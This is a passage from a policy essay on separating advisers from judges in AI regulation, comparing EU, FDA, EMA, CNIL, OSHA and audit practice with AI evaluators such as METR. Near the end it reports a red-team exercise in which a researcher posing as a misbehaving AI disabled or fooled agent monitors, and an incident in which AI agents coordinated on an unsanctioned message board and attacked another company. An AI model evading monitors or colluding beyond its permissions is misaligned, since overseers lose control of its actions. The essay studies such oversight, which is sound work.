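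It is also uncertain whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission may argue that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the Office had discussed those tests with either company and raised no concern, the company could cite the discussion in its defence. The Office's silence alone would probably not establish a legitimate expectation, but the company could still ask for a lower fine.

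Since July 2026 the Office has been allowed to run an EU-level sandbox for certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also enforces the Act against those systems and is responsible for certifying the high-risk ones that need an outside check before sale. It could therefore guide a company on a product, certify that product and later have to decide whether to punish the company.

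The law requires the Commission to hand the certification tests to separate certifying bodies, which partly separates advising from judging. But the company pays those bodies directly, which creates the same financial pressure that accountants face, although the Commission appoints the bodies and can remove them for poor work. The sandbox would cover products such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, but not the underlying model, where the gravest biological and cyber risks arise. Advice on those risks would still come through the dialogues, with no promise about fines.

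### When the FDA withdrew its advice

A company can lose a lot when a regulator's advice is not binding, as happened to uniQure, a gene therapy company developing a treatment for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain illness. A surgeon delivers the treatment directly into the brain, which makes it hard to run a trial with an untreated group. In late 2024 uniQure announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed to a simpler approach, in which the company could apply for accelerated approval by comparing its patients with the records of similar untreated patients.

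In September 2025 uniQure reported that the disease had progressed 75% more slowly over three years in patients who received the high dose, though only 12 of them had been followed for that long. The company's share price more than tripled in a day, and the company raised about $300 million from investors. On 3 November it announced that the FDA no longer accepted the comparison as the main evidence for approval, and the shares lost about half their value that day. In March 2026 uniQure said the FDA had recommended a new randomised trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery.

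The FDA may have been right about the science. People in a database can differ from people who volunteer for brain surgery, and patients sometimes do better on tests just because they know they have had a new treatment. But those weaknesses were already plain in 2024. The FDA centre that reviews gene therapies changed leadership between then and the reversal in 2025, which may explain the reversal better than any new fact. The public account of the original agreement comes mainly from uniQure because the FDA keeps such meetings confidential, so outsiders can't tell how firm the agreement was.

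uniQure had little legal protection either way. Under the FDA's rules, advice from one of its officials is that person's best judgement at the time and does not bind the agency. The company had spent a year preparing an application on the strength of it. Patients also lost time, if the treatment works.

Companies can ask the FDA for a firmer promise, called a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA agrees in writing to the design of a trial. The FDA can withdraw that agreement without the company's consent only if a senior official finds that a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug came to light after the trial began. The developer of the MDMA treatment had such an agreement, but the FDA still refused approval, because agreeing to a trial's design does not commit it to accepting the results.

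The FDA has also used the exception. In 2013 it cancelled an agreement with Amarin, which wanted to sell a fish-oil medicine to more patients on the ground that it lowered their blood fats. Amarin had already completed the agreed trial successfully, but it lost the agreement because the science had changed. Trials of other drugs had suggested that lowering those fats might not prevent heart attacks. The FDA's doubt was reasonable, but five years later a much larger trial found that the medicine did reduce heart attacks and strokes in patients at high risk.

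Copying this exception for AI would be awkward because new evidence arrives so fast. Researchers may find a way round a model's filters within weeks of its release, and almost any such attack could count as a substantial scientific issue. An agreement might therefore cover only one version of a model and last only a few months. It could still stop a regulator from reversing its advice just because its staff had changed.

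### How the designs compare

| Design | Who advises | Who judges | Protection for the company | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI sandbox | National authority | Often the same authority, or a separate certifier | No fine if it follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Exit report only if both sides agree, plus annual reports |
| EU AI Office, for models | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | Can rely on the code to show compliance, with no immunity from fines | The code and its assessment, but not the dialogues |
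| UK financial sandbox | FCA | FCA | Guidance counts as compliance, and waivers or no-action letters cover other cases | Names of firms and most waivers |
| UK data protection sandbox | ICO | ICO | Leniency during the test and a statement of comfort afterwards | Exit reports |
| Utah pilot | State AI office | State AI office and health regulators | Relief from some state rules while it keeps to the agreement | Annual reports to state legislators |
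| FDA meetings | FDA | FDA | None, unless the FDA agrees to a trial design in writing | Little before approval unless the company announces it |

The same organisation advises and judges in almost every row, so these schemes mostly try to control how advice affects a later judgement rather than separate the two roles. They also leave the company liable to anyone it injures. If a developer has good-faith protection, the threat of a large damages claim could therefore still deter carelessness after the regulator has given up its right to fine. That deterrent is weaker if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

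Firmer promises can also make companies more open. Written guidance from the FCA covers only the circumstances it was written for, so a company that leaves out an awkward fact gets less protection. In the pathogen case, a developer that wanted protection for its filters would have to tell the regulator that the first one switches off in long conversations. If the developer withheld that and an attacker exploited the flaw, the regulator could fine the developer without going back on its own advice.

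## Whether walls inside one organisation work

A body that keeps both roles can use firewalls, which are rules that stop its advisers from deciding the case of a developer they advised. Their main appeal is that they can apply to one product at a time. If three of the twelve specialists in the earlier example advise a developer on its filters, the other nine can still judge those filters, and the three advisers can judge models from other developers. If the twelve were split into two separate bodies of six, only six of them could act as judges.

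Firewalls come in three kinds. A staff wall bars the people who advise on a product from judging it. An information wall keeps what the advisers learn from the people who enforce the rules. A decision wall leaves the final ruling to a panel that took no part in advising or investigating.

In the pathogen case, a staff wall would mean that new testers tested the second filter but could read everything the advisers had written. An information wall would keep the testers from learning about the engineer's remark that the first filter switches off in long conversations. Under a decision wall, the advisers could run the final tests, but somebody else would decide whether six successful attacks in 200 were too many.

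Staff and decision walls are meant to reduce bias, while an information wall is meant to encourage developers to talk. But an information wall also removes much of what supporters of a combined body want, because the judge no longer learns what the adviser knows and so knows no more than a separate regulator would. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the judge would detect 160 of the unsafe ones instead of 180. The advisers could still get faults repaired before the judge saw the model.

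### Different people at the European Medicines Agency

In July 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the European Medicines Agency's contacts with drug companies before they apply for approval. Her staff wanted to know whether the people who advised a company were separate from those who later judged its medicine, though she did not object to the advice itself. The Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency* describes a firewall as a way for decision-makers to look at an application "with fresh eyes".

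At the EMA, two coordinators lead the advice and two rapporteurs lead the later assessment. One person could do both jobs for the same medicine. In about 10% of the assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had also coordinated the advice, and in one assessment each year both had. Different sections of the agency's permanent staff already supported the advice and the assessment.

Guido Rasi, then the EMA's director, defended the system in 2017 by writing that "no single person has the final say on a medicine's approval" (Mezher, *EMA to Implement Ombudsman’s Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*, 2019). A rapporteur was one member of a committee of up to 35. O'Reilly replied in the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) that rapporteurs write the draft reports the committee discusses, so their views can shape the whole debate. She accepted that the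 committee sometimes disagreed with them. But a committee can only correct a bias it notices, and most of its members have probably not studied the trial data as closely as the rapporteurs.

The EMA also argued that experts in some fields are so scarce that barring any of them could harm public health. Nearly all the national regulators and companies that answered the Ombudsman's consultation agreed, and some added that using the same experts made decisions more consistent. Many academics and campaign groups saw this consistency as the danger, because an expert might stick to old advice for fear of looking foolish. Companies have good reason to want an assessor who remembers what the agency told them, but a written record of the advice would give them most of that benefit without requiring the same assessor.

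O'Reilly closed the inquiry in July 2019 and suggested that the EMA keep coordinators and rapporteurs separate as far as possible. At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in the advice, and the agency should publish its reasons for any exception it had to make. She also asked for a public log of the advice given on each medicine, naming the experts involved.

The European Medicines Agency agreed that November. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019) says the log would be published once a medicine was allowed on the market. The agency did not include the change in its rules for appointing rapporteurs until February 2025, more than five years later, though it may have followed the principle informally before then. Its *Procedural advice* on appointing rapporteurs (2025) says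 a former coordinator should not "in principle" become a rapporteur for the same medicine. The committee can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the medicine's two rapporteurs.

This wall applies to the people who lead each stage. The rule on former coordinators does not mention the assessors who work under them, so someone who helped write the advice could presumably join the team that assesses the results. An AI institute with a similar rule would need to decide whether the rule covered only the head of a red team or everyone who had suggested a fix.

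There seems to be no published study of whether the change made the EMA's assessments stricter, and its effect would be hard to detect. Suppose the agency made 100 assessments a year, so that 20 in two years involved a rapporteur who had been a coordinator. The EMA told the Ombudsman that about 25% of applicants overall did not win approval, so without bias about 15 of the 20 should be approved. If bias raised the approval rate to 90%, the expected number would be 18. But even without bias, 18 or more would be approved about one time in eleven by chance. Approval figures might therefore not be enough to detect a serious bias under the old system, or its removal under the new one.

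EU law already required a staff wall in one situation. When a company asks the European Medicines Agency to reconsider a refusal, the committee must appoint a different rapporteur. Companies therefore have a right to a new rapporteur if the agency is too strict, but patients have no equivalent right if it is too lenient. A wall in an AI institute could have the same gap if only developers could ask for a second team.

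### The French regulator's promise of silence

The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, relies on an information wall. Its *Charte d’accompagnement des professionnels* (2021) says that its support for companies depends on trust, because they need to be able to discuss their difficulties openly. The CNIL therefore promises companies that ask for support "parfaite étanchéité" (complete separation) from the departments that inspect and punish.

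The promise covers only what the company discloses while receiving support. The CNIL can still act if a customer complains about the same fault or an inspector finds it independently. Under the charter, companies also cannot use support to correct past or continuing breaches. The CNIL wants questions about how the law applies to a company's activities in general, or about a project that has not started.

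These limits protect a developer who asks about a plan better than one who admits a breach. A developer could safely ask the CNIL whether a filter it intended to build would store too much personal data. Asking would be less clearly safe if the filter were already running and breaking the law. The charter doesn't say that advisers would pass the admission on, but it does say that support can't put the breach right. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the developer to fix the filter before asking the CNIL about it.

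Companies also can't check whether the wall is working. If an inspector arrives a month after a frank meeting, the visit may be a coincidence or the result of a leak. The CNIL's president leads the whole organisation and decides whether to open a case, so the promise depends partly on what information reaches the president. Anyone can also, in principle, obtain the CNIL's written answers on request, with trade secrets removed, so a journalist may be able to get part of an answer that the inspectors have agreed not to use.

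Information can pass more freely from enforcers to advisers than the other way. The CNIL uses complaints it has received to choose topics for its "compliance clubs", the regular meetings it holds with some industries. An AI regulator could usefully copy this. Enforcers who had seen several developers make the same mistake could tell the advisers to warn other developers, without revealing anything a company had said in confidence.

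The CNIL has expanded its advice and its enforcement at the same time. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, told members of parliament in *Réponses de Marie Laure Denis au questionnaire* that it had created a sandbox and a closer support programme while changing how it handled complaints and used its powers to impose sanctions. In 2023 it chose the AI platform Hugging Face as one of the first companies in the support programme. It imposed 21 sanctions in 2022 and 87 in 2024. Advising evidently hasn't stopped it from punishing companies, but the totals don't show how many of the 87 sanctions were against companies that had asked it for help.

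Evidence from finance suggests information can get through a wall without anyone formally breaking it. Large financial groups often own both a bank that lends to companies and funds that buy shares in them, and they are supposed to keep the bank's confidential information from the fund managers. In *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates* (2008), Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman found that funds bought more shares in companies that had borrowed from a bank in the same group, and that these investments did unusually well. They linked this to informal channels, such as staff knowing each other or working nearby. Unlike enforcers, fund managers stood to profit from a leak, but AI testers who share a canteen and a small professional circle would still have plenty of chances to talk.

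### Consultants who must report some dangers

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) funds a free advice service, mainly for small businesses. State governments employ the consultants, who visit a workplace at the employer's request, look for hazards and explain how to remove them. They cannot impose fines, and they do not routinely tell inspectors what they find.

OSHA's *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual Chapter 7* (2006) called the consultation service "completely separate" from enforcement, but employers who used the service got some relief from inspection. Inspectors could not normally begin a routine inspection during a full consultation visit, which legally lasted until the deadline for correcting the hazards. According to OSHA, an employer that asked for a full safety and health visit could also get a 90-day deferral from routine inspections. Inspectors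 could still come if a worker complained, someone died, or they had reason to suspect an imminent danger.

In return, the employer has to promise to correct every serious hazard. The Missouri Department of Labor's *What if I refuse to correct a Serious hazard* says employers make this promise when they sign the application. The consultant and the employer agree on a deadline for each hazard, but the employer must remove any imminent danger immediately. If the employer needs longer to correct a hazard, it has to show that it tried in good faith, that the delay was beyond its control, and that it is protecting workers in the meantime. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the programme's manager must refer the employer to the inspectors.

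Employers must also display the list of hazards where the affected workers can see it, for at least three days or until they have corrected the hazards, whichever is longer. The wall therefore does not hide the hazards from the workers most at risk, who can complain to the inspectors if nothing changes. A similar rule in AI would be harder to use when the hazard was a way around a safeguard, because a public notice would help attackers as well as users.

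Government auditors later found that the referral rule was rarely followed. The Office of Inspector General's *Consultation Program Does Not Ensure Worker Safety When Serious Hazards Are Not* (2007) examined visits in Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Virginia between October 2001 and September 2004. Employers had failed to correct 1,215 serious hazards on time, and in 1,202 of these cases nobody referred the employer to the inspectors. Officials in two of the three states said they feared referrals would discourage employers from using the programme.

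The consultants were lenient with extensions too. Auditors checked 399 hazards for which employers had received more time, and for 389 of them found no record that the consultants had first made sure workers had temporary protection. The extra time left workers potentially exposed for an average of 84 to 109 days, depending on the state. OSHA replied that some of this was poor record-keeping, which could be true, since workers may have had protection that nobody recorded.

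OSHA also pointed out that employers corrected most hazards on time. The auditors counted 28,169 corrected hazards in the three states, and the 1,215 late ones were about 4% of the total. The service probably prevented many injuries. But its advisers almost never used the exception meant to make the wall safe, although the rule required them to. OSHA accepted the auditors' recommendation to enforce the rule.

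An AI adviser could face even stronger pressure to keep quiet than a state programme, which still has thousands of small employers to advise if one leaves. There are only about five frontier developers, so an institute that lost one would lose about a fifth of the field. Its staff would know that when they decided whether a danger was serious enough to report.

### A separate panel to decide

The CNIL also has a wall between investigating a case and deciding it. Its president decides whether to open a case and names an investigator from among the commission's 18 members. The investigator gathers the evidence and proposes a penalty. A panel of six other members then hears both the investigator and the company, and decides without the investigator in the room. Panel members cannot take part in inspections or in handling complaints.

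France strengthened this kind of wall after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The French banking commission had inspected an investment firm called Dubus, opened disciplinary proceedings against it and then reprimanded it. In *Dubus v. France* (2009), the court found that the commission had not clearly separated prosecuting, investigating and punishing. This violated the firm's right to an impartial tribunal, because the firm could reasonably have believed that the same people had prosecuted and judged it.

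The court objected to the lack of a clear division between these jobs inside the commission. It did not say that they must belong to different organisations. In 2010 France replaced the commission with a new authority that had its own sanctions committee, and in 2011 it removed the CNIL's president and vice-presidents from the panel that imposes fines.

In 2011 the court was more accepting when Italy's competition authority both investigated and fined the drug company Menarini, because Italian courts could re-examine the whole case and that was enough to protect the company. The EU's courts have a similar power to review fines that the European Commission imposes on developers of general-purpose models. A strong right of appeal can therefore make up for weak separation between investigating and punishing, at least for the company being fined.

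However, both rulings concerned a regulator that might be too harsh. Dubus feared that an official who had accused it would be determined to convict it. People usually worry that advisers will be too lenient, which the developer has no reason to complain about. Those who might suffer from a faulty model often have no right to appeal, and may not know there was a case.

A panel also rules only on the cases that reach it. If an adviser persuades colleagues that a weakness is minor, the president may never open a case, however independent the panel is. The CNIL separates its panel from investigators more thoroughly than from advisers. Panel members also belong to the full commission, which can take up difficult requests for advice under the 2021 charter. Unless they stepped aside, they could help answer a company's question and later vote on its fine.

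Fast procedures can also weaken the arrangement. Of the CNIL's 87 sanctions in 2024, 69 came from a simplified procedure in which one panel member can decide alone and the fine cannot exceed €20,000. That seems sensible for small cases. But when an AI model is close to launch, a regulator would want a fast procedure for the largest cases too, and a developer in a hurry would press for one.

The panel can make a difference only if its decision is final. The internal council that gave the FDA unfavourable feedback on Aduhelm had not been part of the joint working group, but officials could overrule it.

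### Walls inside private firms

The wall inside Britain's largest accounting firms is mainly financial. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their businesses by June 2024. Each practice has its own accounts and a board with a majority of independent members. Audit partners' pay should broadly reflect the profits of the audit practice, and the regulator does not want consulting to subsidise audits year after year.

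Under these rules, a partner who upsets a client has less reason to worry about losing consulting work for colleagues. The partner still has reason to fear losing the audit itself, which the client pays for. The wall also doesn't address the self-review threat, which is the risk that a firm ends up auditing its own work. Other rules address that threat by limiting what a firm may sell to the companies it audits. The regulator inspects a sample of audits each year, but it would be difficult to say how much of any improvement came from the wall, because the firms were also spending more on quality and dropping risky clients during the same period.

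EY planned to go further by splitting its worldwide business into two companies, but abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its American leaders objected. One dispute was over the tax specialists, whom both businesses needed because they help auditors check clients' tax figures and also give tax advice that the consulting side sells. With a wall, the firm can still lend a specialist to an audit, but a full split would have forced it to assign each one to a single company.

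The European Union instead restricts what the private companies that certify medical devices may say to manufacturers. A certifier must not offer consultancy on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices it assesses. It may still discuss what evidence it expects. In 2022 European authorities issued guidance encouraging certifiers and manufacturers to hold a "structured dialogue" before and during the assessment, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed putting this dialogue into law.

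A certifier can tell a company what evidence is missing, but it should not recommend a fix. For example, it can tell an insulin pump maker that the alarm has been tested only in a quiet room and that it will need results from a noisy ward, but it should not recommend a particular speaker. In the pathogen case, a certifier could say that the developer had provided no results for long conversations, but could not suggest a second filter. American rules for credit rating agencies draw a similar line between feedback and recommendations, and it has the same weakness, because a recommendation can be phrased as a question. If a tester asks whether the developer has thought of checking the model's answers, any engineer would recognise that as a suggestion to check them.

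Device certifiers must also have different people carry out the assessment and make the final decision. This separation and the restriction on consultancy support each other. If an assessor's questions have started to turn into design advice, the final reviewer may notice, provided the file records the conversations well.

The EU's AI Act also forbids the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems from doing consultancy that could compromise their independence. A similar rule would be harder to apply to frontier models. A device certifier can often explain what is missing by referring to an established standard, whereas an AI evaluator may have to invent the test, and telling the developer what would pass could amount to telling it what to build.

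### When an adviser learns of a grave danger

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case has already released its model. During a support meeting, an engineer says that the first filter switches off in long conversations, and the adviser confirms that the model then gives useful help with growing a pathogen. The developer promises a fix in three weeks but refuses to restrict the model until then, and the body's enforcers don't know about the failure or the refusal.

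| Rule | Can the adviser tell the enforcers? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wall, as at the EMA | Yes | New staff judge the fault using the adviser's notes |
| Information wall, on the terms of the CNIL's 2021 charter | Not under the charter, which has no exception for grave danger | The adviser can only urge the developer to act |
| Information wall with an exception, as in the OSHA programme | Yes, and the adviser must if the developer leaves people exposed to an imminent danger | Enforcers can investigate at once |
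| Decision wall, like the CNIL's panel | Yes, unless an information wall forbids it | Investigators take the case to the panel, which needs an emergency procedure |
| Ban on consultancy, as for device certifiers | The certifier already knows, because it is also the judge | It can refuse or suspend the certificate |

A complete information wall has the worst result in this case. Attackers could use the fault for three weeks while the only body with the power to restrict the model kept the fault secret from its own enforcers. French law requires officials to tell a prosecutor about crimes they discover in their work, but a weak filter is probably not a crime. An official who feared an epidemic might well break the promise of confidentiality. If so, it would be more honest to write the exception down in advance, so that developers know what they are agreeing to.

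The international code of ethics for accountants makes exceptions to the duty of confidentiality. If consultants discover that a client seems to be breaking the law, and their own firm also audits that client, they generally have to tell the firm's auditors. An accountant may also go straight to the authorities when a breach of the law is about to cause substantial harm. The duty still covers ordinary commercial secrets.

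An exception has a cost, because some developers will stop mentioning their gravest faults. Let *f* be the share of grave faults that developers would repair promptly on advice alone, and *r* the share that they would still disclose if they knew about the exception. If every disclosed fault then gets a prompt repair, and the hidden ones do not, the exception leads to more repairs when

*r* > *f*.

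If developers would repair 75% of grave faults on advice alone, the exception does more good than harm as long as it deters less than a quarter of disclosures. In the American workplace programme, employers corrected about 96% of serious hazards on time. At that rate, strict referrals would have done more harm than good if they had stopped more than about 4% of hazards from being disclosed. The officials who feared driving employers away may therefore have been right to worry, although the 96% might have been lower if employers had known how rarely anyone was referred.

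The formula gives every fault equal weight, which is reasonable for loose guard rails but not for a fault that could help start an epidemic. If the faults that developers are slowest to repair are also the most dangerous, an exception can be worthwhile even when it deters many disclosures. This favours making a narrow exception for grave dangers to the public and keeping ordinary breaches behind the wall.

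The body could preserve more candour by limiting what enforcers may do with a report. They could order the developer to restrict the model until it had repaired the filter, but not fine it for a fault that it had disclosed promptly. EU sandboxes already separate fines from orders in a similar way. In the pathogen case, the developer would lose some sales for three weeks but would not be fined for the fault its engineer disclosed. If the developer had hidden the fault and an inspector found it, it would face both the restriction and a fine.

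Somebody also has to decide whether a danger is grave. The adviser knows the most about it but has a relationship with the developer to protect. The American consultants rarely reported employers, even when the rule gave them little discretion. A better rule would give the developer a fixed time to block the attack, say 24 hours from when the adviser records the fault. If the developer missed that deadline, the record would go automatically to an official outside the advice team, who could order the restriction.

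Even then, an adviser could avoid triggering the time limit by calling the fault minor or leaving it out of the notes. An outside auditor would need to read a sample of the advisers' files each year and repeat some of their tests. Only an audit of this kind revealed the 1,202 missing referrals.

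## Whether AI has enough experts and secure access to separate the roles

Keeping advisers and judges apart requires enough experts to fill both roles, and both groups need access to the model. Older fields can usually manage this. The European Medicines Agency draws its rapporteurs from national agencies across Europe, and a company that has bought consulting from one large accounting firm can hire another for its audit. Frontier AI has about five developers and few people who can test their models well. Outside the EU, those people can usually see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

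### Few experts, and findings that soon go out of date

METR, the American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, lists about two dozen technical staff on its website. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs people who follow the latest research, and it has to compete with developers to hire them. If METR split 24 people into one team of 12 to advise developers and another to judge them, some subjects would have one specialist, or none, on one of the teams.

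People also move between jobs that are supposed to check each other. Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) is a guide to carrying out California's law on frontier AI. By the time it came out in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. The guide discloses all three moves. Brundage and colleagues' proposals for AI audits also had contributors from METR and Apollo Research, which might one day carry out such audits. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer or an evaluator would rule out many of the people who understand the subject.

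Giving a second team secure access is probably easier than finding the staff for it. Each extra team that sees an unreleased model could leak it, so if each team had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, having two teams would raise the total to about 4%. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. A developer will want to know that a second team is as careful. But the two teams could work at different times in the same secure room, on the same copy of the model, and keep separate notes.

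Time is harder for an adviser and a separate judge to share. AISI's deepest tests can take several weeks, and if the judge started only after the adviser and the developer had finished, the judge's testing time would be added to the adviser's. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. According to Kelly, Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models between them on 22 September 2026.

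One answer is to judge the company instead of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how four developers used and monitored AI agents internally. The assessment ended on 16 March, and METR published it about nine weeks later, on 19 May. METR expected the risks to grow substantially within months and plans to repeat the exercise. But a company's monitoring and decision-making change more slowly than its models, so a newcomer has more time to learn them and the adviser's head start matters less.

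### How access can bend a judgement without money

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report, along with the models' unedited written reasoning. None of the companies had the right to approve the result. METR worked on much weaker terms in its first years, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, so in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* it asked people not to describe those tests as audits.

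Even so, METR disclosed in the 2026 report that its need for good relationships with the four companies had affected its work, although it had taken no money from any of them. Any company could drop out before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal the withdrawal. Companies could also redact what they liked. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and mentioned one only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

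If companies can leave an evaluation silently, the published results can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at four. If two of those four drop out, readers see problems at two of eight companies, or 25% instead of 40%. The evaluator may also soften a finding to stop a company from leaving.

An evaluator that cares only about the public interest can also have reason to keep quiet. Suppose publishing an awkward fact about a developer would do 4 units of public good. The evaluator expects to test the developer's next five models, and each test would do 2 units of good, so continued access is worth 10. If publishing carries a 50% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 5, and the evaluator does more good by keeping quiet. At a 30% chance, the expected loss is 3, and it should publish. This reverses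 the bargain in responsive regulation, because the developer can punish the evaluator.

Separating advisers from judges doesn't stop developers from denying evaluators access, and it could make the problem worse. A developer that shuts out a body doing both jobs also loses its advice. If the jobs are split, the developer can keep working with the adviser while shutting out the judge. A legal right of access is therefore more important when the roles are separate.

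### AISI's access and the White House

AISI's difficulty in September 2026 had a different cause. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed Politico's report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for the models to be withheld because it wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic said at the time that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Earlier that year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

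On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The usually quoted figure of 17 days runs from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. But the press had noticed by 9 September that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, so AISI lacked access to that model for at least a month.

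A second British body would not have helped, since the request would have applied to it too. A British law compelling access would have forced the companies to choose between obeying it and following a request from their own government. They might have complied with the law or, as Reynolds fears, delayed selling the model in Britain. Britain's bargaining power depends partly on how much developers want British customers.

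### The American centre's independence

Developers do not control the American testing centre, CAISI, but it has little protection from politicians. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, had resigned by 21 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. When the Associated Press examined the centre in November, the head of its parent institute was filling in as director.

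The centre may have stopped publishing reports for political reasons. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote in June that the administration had told it to stop. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model could help hackers may itself be useful to them. But customers and legislators can't act on findings they never see, so a government could publish the verdict while keeping the method secret.

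Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were asked after this to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since ties to the White House may get the centre better access to models even if officials there don't welcome some of its results.

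OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a competent tester and may also prefer voluntary testing to a regulator with powers over it. Outsiders can't tell from the request which matters more to OpenAI.

American policy similarly concentrates roles, but in a more secret setting. A June 2026 executive order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the threshold at which a model's hacking ability becomes a concern and decide which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the government checks these decisions, so errors could go unnoticed. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before officials decide.

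These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on fees from the government rather than from developers. An honest assessor at such a centre would have little to fear from OpenAI, but might worry about displeasing the Defense Department. Using these centres would also add a step to a process that gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners.

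### METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR pays for its work with donations and a small contract with the EU AI Office. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Its donors also include AISI, so if the British government asked METR for a second opinion on safeguards that AISI had helped to design, METR would be judging the work of one of its funders.

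METR also advises developers. It prototyped the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured levels of a model's ability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. When METR reviews a company's risk assessment, it may be judging a method it helped invent. METR's list of publications includes its recommendations to OpenAI on experiments with the gpt-oss models, OpenAI's response, and a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage.

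In spring 2026 a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes planning the attacks. An AI model has to do much of its planning in writing that a monitor can read. METR used these results in its risk report, which also covered Anthropic.

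METR's involvement in this work was at the lowest level, because it found faults but did not design the repairs. The conflict of interest would grow if Anthropic rebuilt the monitors based on METR's suggestions and the same researcher then evaluated them in the next report. METR has two dozen technical staff, so it could still assign a different researcher to that evaluation.

Its hardest test so far came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR stated that the report pointed out every redaction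 by OpenAI that was important to the report's conclusions.

Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits on one short inquiry. That equals 4% of CAISSI's annual budget. The investigators warned that relying on AI to study the incident could weaken their findings. An AI model that reads millions of lines of logs may miss the same things as another model from the same company, or could in principle hide what that model did. Investigators could have a rival's model check a sample of the logs, if OpenAI allowed the logs to be shared outside the company.

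METR did not present those six days as a full inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said a full inquiry could take weeks or months because investigators would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the planned fixes address the cause. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted a law that forces companies to accept investigators after serious incidents.

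### Personal ties

Critics of METR have focused on its staff's personal and professional connections. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Some critics also say that people at METR have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has given much attention and money to the dangers of AI.

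A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. That settles the order of events, though people usually discuss a board seat for some time before taking it. METR has also said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, which is true but doesn't answer a worry about family. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. Some ties could also bias an investigator against a developer, since concern about the dangers of AI could make the investigator too harsh.

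The report was not flattering to OpenAI. The ties matter more for the next report, because a board member's spouse should not lead an investigation of the same company. METR can choose someone else to lead it, and its stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

### The OpenAI dismissals

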